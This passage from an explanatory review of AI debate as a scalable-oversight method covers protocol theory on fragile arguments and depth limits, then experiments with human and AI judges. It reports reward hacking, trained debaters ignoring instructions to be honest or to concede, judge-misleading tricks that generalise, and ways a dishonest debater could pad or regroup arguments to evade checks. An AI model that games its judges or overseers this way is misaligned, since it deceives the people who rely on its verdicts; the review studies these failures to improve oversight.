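| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1,024 |

Alice could do this just by halving the computation repeatedly, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as the natural way to break down the check. Since *ρ* is 2 at every level, a limit of 2 would never stop her, however long the computation was. Bob's chance of finding a single false step among *T* steps would be one in *T*.

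A limit on fragility at each level therefore fails unless the rules also limit the number of levels. Li and colleagues' protocol fixes the depth, and their guarantee of 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> depends on it. With *ρ* = 2 and three levels, the longest "all must be true" argument Alice can make has eight end points.

Developers could also directly limit the product of the *ρ* values along each path. Li and colleagues don't propose this, but the same proof would work if that product were at most 64. Alice could then use one split with a *ρ* of 16 and two with a *ρ* of 2, or three with a *ρ* of 4. Bob would catch a false answer in at least one run out of 64.

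Regrouping can cause a different problem when the rule is a majority vote. Suppose only four of nine papers support Alice's claim. She sorts all nine into three groups of three, with two supporting papers in each of two groups. She then says, truthfully, that most papers in two of the three groups support the claim. No split has a *ρ* above 2, and none of her answers is false, so Bob's sampling can't catch her. The aggregation rule has to reject this arrangement because a claim can win in most groups without the support of most papers. As with padding, the protocol relies on people to agree only to valid rules.

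### The fewest questions a judge can ask

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. They consider a checker that combines the judge with an honest Bob. It has access to Alice's whole tree of sub-claims, can question her without limit, and can choose each question for the human judge based on the earlier answers. If every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least *ρ*, a checker that is wrong with probability at most *ε* must be able to ask the human judge at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> questions.

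With *ρ* = 4, three levels and *ε* = 5%, the lower bound is 58 questions. Li and colleagues' protocol uses 191 runs, a little over three times as many. They call the protocol "instance-optimal" because the lower bound applies to every tree of sub-claims, not only to the hardest ones.

The argument with 1,024 steps shows how the proof works. Suppose all the steps are true and the checker may ask 100 questions. The chance that it asks about a given step, averaged over all the steps, is at most 100/1,024, or just under 10%, so at least one step has a chance no higher than that. If that step were false, the conclusion would be false too, but the checker would behave the same way unless it asked about that step. It would therefore accept the false conclusion almost as often as the true one. For other aggregation rules, the proof replaces the single step with a sensitive block that the checker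 seldom asks about.

The lower bound requires every end point to be a different question, because if all 1,024 steps ended at the same question, one answer would settle them all.

It also treats human judgement as a black box, so the answer to one question does not restrict the answers to others. Chen and colleagues show how much a judge can gain when the answers are related. In one of their protocols, the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula like a straight line or a simple curve. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a false line is wrong almost everywhere, and checking one random point will probably expose it. The judge needs to ask such an oracle only one question, however fragile the computation is. The guarantee holds only against an AI with limited computing power.

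Chen and colleagues suggest using this protocol to check computations that draw on a large database, since a standard method can extend any database into a low-degree polynomial. Nobody knows of a formula like this for human judgement. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the classical methods would work for people, because a protocol would essentially have to "read the code" behind their judgements. They leave open whether some weaker assumption would help.

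They also raise the possibility of exploiting the limits on Alice's computing power. The lower bound lets her use any strategy, but a real debater can do only so much computation.

### The cost to honest debaters

Bob also wins when a fragile argument is correct. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim, an honest Alice who says so loses under a limit of 4. The protocol also could not settle the question if only 49 papers supported the claim, because one error about any of the other 50 would overturn the honest answer, "no".

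A looser limit allows closer votes but requires more runs. The table, calculated from Li and colleagues' formulas, shows this trade-off for surveys of 99 papers at each of three levels.

| Limit on *ρ* | Supporting papers needed, out of 99 | Runs for a 95% chance of catching a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 23 |
| 4 | 66 | 191 |
| 10 | 55 | 2,995 |
| 50 | 50 | About 374,000 |

Long chains of reasoning do worst. In a proof with 100 necessary steps, *ρ* is 100 in total, however Alice groups the steps. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement of prover-estimator debate, Barnes made the related point that stability and compactness trade off, and that what matters is how quickly a debate produces evidence about which debater is dishonest. In Li and colleagues' protocol, *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> measures this. A short, fragile argument can be as easy to check as a longer, more stable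 one.

Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural when a debate relies on human judgement. They think people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on many uncertain judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. This is a good reason to distrust a chain of 100 judgements about whether studies are well designed, but a weaker reason to reject a mathematical proof, where each step may be certain.

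Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This can correct one person's mistake, but it doesn't make a long chain less fragile. Suppose Alice supports each of 100 necessary steps with three pieces of evidence, two of which must be sound. A lie about one step now requires two false pieces of evidence out of 300, so Bob's chance of finding one of them is one in 150, down from one in 100 without the extra evidence. Independent evidence helps when it replaces the chain, as in the earlier example of three studies with a *ρ* of 1.5.

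A more technical way to add evidence would be to rewrite the argument as algebra, so that one false step causes errors in many places. Irving pointed out in the same discussion that this would always work if the argument only had to be stable. But the honest debater also has to know the answers to her sub-claims, and she generally couldn't answer the ones this rewriting produces. Li and colleagues require the same of Alice, so this method would not make her fragile arguments usable under their protocol.

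### What improves on prover-estimator debate

Li and colleagues' protocol accepts the same class of arguments as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee. Its chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> on every question, not just on average, so repeated runs catch any false answer with high probability.

Bob's strategy is also simpler because he follows the same instructions against every opponent. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning neither can do better by departing from it, whatever the other does.

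The new protocol does not make the signal from a single debate much stronger. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice wins every run, but a dishonest one may still win 63 out of 64. Developers could reward Alice only if she won 191 runs in a row, so that a false answer would earn the reward at most 5% of the time. Each reward would require up to 191 judgements. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable and tractable when honesty is a dominant strategy, but they report no experiments with trained debaters.

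## What have experiments found about turns, formats and trained debaters?

Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate, but most experiments use much simpler rules. The two sides exchange a few short messages in ordinary text, and a judge then gives a verdict.

### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

Much of the early work used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue for different answers before human judges in one-turn and two-turn debates. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither length significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

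In *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. According to Carro and colleagues, debate outperformed consultancy in this setting. The debaters' skill mattered, because strong human debaters helped the judges but GPT-4 did not.

Khan and colleagues (2024) kept the hidden text but used language models as debaters. In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, they found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) covered mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

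These results depend heavily on hiding the text from the judge. Suppose a story describes a coat as red on page 3, and its owner dyes it blue on page 40. If the dishonest debater quotes page 3 and the honest one quotes page 40, the judge learns the answer without assessing any difficult reasoning. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. This suggests some of the early gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping it check an argument.

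Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, also argue that hiding a text from the judge is a poor way to simulate a gap in ability. The judge may still notice that a debater has contradicted itself. If a lie is one that only an expert could detect, the judge may believe it even with every relevant document. Most of the newer experiments use debaters that are more capable than the judge and have no secret text.

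### The same debates before people and AI models

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In a debate about supersonic aircraft, one debater might defend the true claim that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market, while its opponent claimed that the policy only supported exploratory research. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

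Each participant chose an answer, read one debate, and chose again. The debaters wrote their messages simultaneously, so neither could reply to the other within a round. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change (*p* = 0.028, meaning a change at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if debate had no effect). In the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant.

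The debate group improved much more, but it started ten points lower. After the debate, its members were still only a little more accurate than guessing between two answers. When Carro and colleagues tested whether the correction carried over to a different question on the same topic, accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

Confident participants were right more often. Among everyone who had read a debate about the question they answered, including people who then discussed it in groups, 61.3% chose the correct answer. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% did. A developer could use only the confident verdicts, but would have to discard nearly three quarters of all verdicts.

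The results for AI judges were mixed. The table gives the judges' accuracy when Carro and colleagues did not instruct them to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
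| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell, but not significantly at the usual 5% threshold. Gemma, a small open model, went from fairly accurate to slightly worse than guessing.

The larger models already knew most of the answers, so a debate could improve few of their answers and could mislead them on many. To make the comparison with people fairer, Carro and colleagues also instructed the models to believe either the true or the false general claim. Under these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, both significant gains. The other three large models barely changed. The study's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is therefore a little too broad. An instructed belief may also behave differently from one a person has held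 for years.

Debate and consultancy can produce similar average accuracy but have opposite effects depending on what the judge believes at the start. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and was instructed to hold a true belief, debate raised its accuracy slightly, from 91% to 93%, while consultancy lowered it from 92% to 75%. When the instructed belief was false, debate lowered accuracy from 13% to 8%, and consultancy raised it from 11% to 21%. This may be because a debate always includes arguments for what the judge already believes, while a consultant argues for only one side and sometimes contradicts the judge.

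Carro and colleagues also tried ways of combining several judges. When groups of people voted after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. When each vote counted in proportion to the voter's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

When the judges were AI models, discussion could undo what they had gained from the debate. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and those who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong. Without a consensus rule, 25.8% of minority judges who started from the true belief abandoned the correct answer, while 17.7% of those who started from the false belief adopted it. Panels of different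 models showed the opposite pattern.

### Using debate to label answers for training

Elasky and colleagues tested how often a judge's verdicts are right, which matters to developers who train models on those verdicts. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A stronger model proposed an answer, and the same model, acting as a critic, decided whether to agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The judge saw the problem and the whole answer, so the test did not depend on hiding a text from it.

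The judges were scored by macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for correct answers and for wrong ones. Each F1 score combines the share of those answers that the judge identifies with how often the judge is right when it gives that label. Accuracy can make a judge who accepts every answer look good. If 70% of answers are correct, such a judge has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 41%, because its F1 score for wrong answers is zero.

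The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone, and how many points of macro-F1 debate gained over consultancy.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
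| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Debate helped three of the five pairs and had no measurable effect on the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points, so the size of the effect also depends on the prompt.

The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain the difference. The first three debaters all beat their judges by roughly 9 to 13 points, yet only the first pair benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the pairs that did not benefit, the critic and the judge were about equally good at recognising correct answers. The rate at which those judges checked claims also fell by tens of percentage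 points once the critic joined in.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so overall ability may explain part of the pattern. But a developer could check both conditions before using debate, by testing whether the critic classifies better than the judge and reading a sample of the judge's verdicts.

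In the pairs that benefited from debate, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected stayed roughly the same. In training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat its mistake, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

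### One turn or several

Elasky and colleagues' main debate format had two rounds of speeches after the proposed answer. When they removed the rebuttals and left only the answer and the critic's opening position, the judges did just as well. A post about the same research, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, also reports no benefit from rebuttals.

These tasks may need few turns because one concrete objection can settle them. If the critic gives an input that makes a program return the wrong result, the judge can check it without hearing from either side again. Fewer objections to a research plan or a contract can be checked this way. Elasky and colleagues also tested models that had not been trained to debate, and they leave open whether rebuttals would be useful during training.

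Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies scalable oversight, addressed that question in 2026 with a cheaper substitute for training. It sampled 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a judge scored the results. It then used best-of-*n* selection, which draws *n* solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest score, and did the same for critiques and rebuttals.

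If a solution has rank *r* out of *N*, where the best has rank *N*, best-of-*n* selects it with probability

(*r*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The first term is the chance that no draw beats it, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse. With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and about an 18% chance when *n* is 10. Raising *n* imitates training because it shifts the model's answers towards what the judge rewards. If the judge has a weakness, raising *n* also makes solutions that exploit it more likely to be selected.

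On programming problems, selecting solutions with the judge alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. On mathematical proofs in Lean, however, it raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, so the extra turn helped wrong solutions more than right ones.

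The extra text in a longer debate might help by itself, so Arcadia Alignment let the model that proposed solutions think for as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate did better than this extra thinking on the programming problems and visual puzzles, but worse on the Lean proofs.

The main experiment covered only 28 questions, because each one required about 52,500 model responses. The judge gave its verdict in a single token, without reasoning. The debaters couldn't reason privately either, so a critic often listed several false flaws before it found a real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust it. A critic that could think first might need fewer turns.

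Kenton and colleagues compared the same three formats in real training. In the first, Alice wrote a solution and the judge gave a verdict. The second added a critique from Bob, and the third also added Alice's reply to Bob. In preliminary experiments with the ordinary judge, they found no advantage in letting Alice reply. They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With the weakened judge, each additional message kept the judge reliable for longer and made Alice's solutions more accurate.

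With the weakened judge and a reply from Alice, the solutions were nearly as accurate as with the ordinary judge and no reply, so the extra turn made up for much of the judge's lost ability.

The experiments may disagree about rebuttals because their judges differed in how well they could assess an answer on their own. Rebuttals helped two kinds of judges that could hardly reason by themselves, and added nothing for judges that could examine the answer themselves. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the Lean result is an exception and the tasks and models also differed. It suggests that the right turn limit depends on the judge. None of these formats had more than a few turns, while the debate about counting primes had ten exchanges.

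### Going deeper into one objection

Some systems let an objection lead to more specific ones. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for unacknowledged weaknesses in scientific papers. Five AI sceptics each focus on one type of problem, such as experimental method or reproducibility. When a sceptic raises a concern, another model replies on the authors' behalf, and the sceptic revises or withdraws the concern. A moderator may then open a more specific concern beneath it, and a review panel examines the surviving concerns at the end.

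The researchers tested the system on 100 papers with weaknesses that reviewers or later papers had already pointed out. Coverage is the share of these known weaknesses that appear among the system's ten highest-ranked concerns. Precision is the share of the system's concerns that match a known weakness.

Without the review panel, the first level of more specific concerns raised coverage from 14.9% to 34.0% and precision from 21.4% to 34.6%. A second level, measured with the panel included, had a different effect.

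| Levels below the original concern | New branches per paper | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 36.1% | 40.3% |
| 2 | 14.8 | 37.4% | 22.1% |

The second level nearly tripled the number of branches but added only 1.3 percentage points of coverage and lowered precision by 18.2 points. The models were splitting already specific concerns into narrow or overlapping ones. The researchers therefore limited the system to one level.

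This looks like Alice's padding when she states her passport point three times, except that nothing rewarded it here. The scoring rule penalises repetition because each known weakness can match only one concern. If the system states the same concern twice, the second version counts as a miss.

Lower precision does not necessarily mean the extra concerns were false. The researchers examined 100 unmatched concerns from the version with one level. They judged that 13 contained factual errors, 40 described a real weakness in more detail than the reference list did, 27 were plausible but absent from the list, and 20 were already in the paper. They were grading their own system, so these figures may be generous. True but redundant points also take time to read, which is a problem for a judge who has little of it.

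The result is weak evidence about recursive debate, because *Tree-of-Concerns* keeps the surviving concerns from every branch instead of following a single path, so its output grows as the tree gets deeper. It also has no weaker judge for the models to persuade. But the experiment suggests that current models can run out of useful ways to divide a point after one or two levels.

### Narrowing a disagreement together

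Jiang and colleagues changed the aim of the exchange instead of its length. In their disagreement resolution method, two AI consultants start with different answers and work together to find out which is correct. At each turn, both identify the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. Each then decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. The exchange stops when they agree or run out of turns, and a weaker judge gives the final answer. In the debates used for comparison, neither side could change its answer.

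One experiment compared disagreement resolution with debate on three sets of expert-level questions, using cases where at least one consultant started with the correct answer. The judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate, an average gain of 12.9 percentage points. The gain reached 27.5 points in one condition.

A short calculation shows when this method should win. Let *T* be the probability that the consultants agree on the true answer, and *F* the probability that they agree on a false one. Suppose that the judge accepts any answer they agree on, and that otherwise it picks the true one with probability *q*. The judge's accuracy is then

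*T* + *q*(1 − *T* − *F*).

In a debate the consultants never agree, so the judge's accuracy is *q*. If *q* is the same in both methods, disagreement resolution does better whenever *T*/(*T* + *F*) is greater than *q*, meaning that the consultants' agreements are right more often than the judge's choices.

For example, suppose the judge can only guess between two answers, so *q* is 50%. If the consultants agree on the truth 60% of the time and on a falsehood 20% of the time, disagreement resolution gives an accuracy of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 70%. If *q* is 80% instead, disagreement resolution gives 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 76% and debate gives 80%, so a strong judge can be less accurate when relying on the consultants' agreement.

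Jiang and colleagues assume that both consultants are reasonably well calibrated when they argue that disagreement resolution helps weak judges. To measure calibration, they code a consultant's choice as 1 if it picks the true answer and 0 if it doesn't, then average the squared difference between that number and the consultant's confidence in the true answer. A consultant with a low average makes choices that match its confidence, but those choices can still be wrong. For example, a consultant that puts 0% on the true answer and chooses the false one has a difference of 0, the best possible result.

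Disagreement resolution assumes that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Jiang and colleagues argue that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat debate just as easily. But debate gives an honest opponent a reason to expose a lie, whereas in disagreement resolution the judge accepts a false answer if the liar persuades the other consultant. The experiment compares two ways for cooperative models to inform a judge, so it does not show that cooperation would restrain a model that is trying to win.

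The crux, like the disputed sub-claim in a recursive debate, gives the judge something small to decide. The consultants here narrow their disagreement voluntarily, whereas in Barnes and Christiano's human debates, rules forced the debaters to do so because dishonest ones avoided it.

### Training debaters to win

The experiments described so far mostly used models that hadn't been trained to debate, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. Training makes debaters better at both honest argument and deception, and experiments have to determine which improves faster. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, states that judges should become more accurate as debaters improve if models get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them.

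Anthropic (2023) had earlier trained models for debates in which two players argued over two possible answers, but the training did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues were the first to report an improvement. Both projects used questions from QuALITY and gave each debater the wrong answer half the time, so the training rewarded models for defending falsehoods as well as truths. Both measured whether the judge chose correctly, but a developer who uses debate for training also needs to know whether the model's own answers improve.

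In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that rate but soon overtook the judge. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution. As training went on, Alice's reward rose while her solutions became less accurate. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. When Bob also criticised each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy did not fall after peaking.

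| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. The gain is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and would probably keep training the baseline model as it got worse.

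The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose Alice submits 75 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones, and the judge accepts 70 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is about 0.58. If the judge later accepts 20 of the wrong ones and still accepts 70 of the correct ones, the coefficient falls to about 0.19. The percentage of right verdicts falls only from 85% to 75%, which partly conceals how much worse the judge has become at distinguishing good solutions from bad ones.

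Training to win also overrode the models' instructions. One version of Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and treat the truth as his main duty. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when he behaved the same as with a prompt that asked for the strongest case against Alice. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction because correct answers won more often. Asking debaters to be honest or restrained is therefore unlikely to enforce a limit if breaking it helps them win.

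Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment. The model's solutions also became more accurate, but the judge was increasingly misled. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. The model had nearly mastered them before training, and Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

Solutions can improve while verdicts get worse, because Alice only needs correct solutions to win more often than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 40% of her correct solutions and 10% of her wrong ones, it makes many mistakes, but she still gains by being right. A developer who relies on the verdicts could not tolerate these mistakes, though one who only wants better answers might.

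Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they conclude that the critic, Bob, has to learn alongside Alice. Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from selecting better critiques, and a fixed, prompted critic was enough on most questions.

The two experiments may both be right. Best-of-*n* selection can only choose among outputs the model already produces, and it treats each question separately. Full training can teach Alice a trick that works on every question, and a fixed Bob would never learn to counter it. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a better critic may become valuable only after Alice has learned to exploit the fixed one, and its selection may have been too weak to reach that point.

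Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that tricks for misleading a judge carry over easily to new problems. Training on only a fifth of the problems reduced the model's gains in solving new problems more than its gains in convincing the judge. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. If so, a model could learn from a few exploitable questions how to mislead the judge on many others.

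Kenton and colleagues also found limits to what a critic can learn. They trained the critic, Bob, separately, with the correct answers available for scoring. Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well, but learned only slowly to convince the judge of its assessments. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for Bob to learn from them. A debate can therefore fail even when the honest debater has the correct answer and a turn to give it.

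The debate rules may have made this harder. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, not whether her reasoning was sound. Even if Bob exposed a false step, the answer could still be right by luck, so the judge sometimes had to solve the problem independently. In the theory of recursive debate, a false step decides the outcome, so the judge can stop there.

### Has anyone tested splitting under a fixed limit?

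None of these experiments tested whether a debater can evade a limit by splitting its argument. A direct test would hold the evidence and total word count fixed and vary only the number of messages or sub-claims. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, they removed text as well as turns. Arcadia Alignment's extra rounds added new arguments, and its control for length gave the proposer more thinking time without dividing the same case into more parts. Carro and colleagues did not vary the debaters' limits on turns or words.

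Kenton and colleagues came closest by asking Alice to write her solution as a series of numbered steps, each with a character limit. They hoped small steps would be easier for the judge to check. Instead, Alice's accuracy peaked at a lower level than with ordinary solutions and later fell faster. They suspect keeping to the format distracted her from the mathematics.

Bob took no part in that experiment, so nobody could point to a false step. The judge had to read every step, whereas in a step challenge it would have checked only the disputed one. Short steps alone did not protect the judge, but the experiment did not test whether they would help an opponent who could choose which step to attack.
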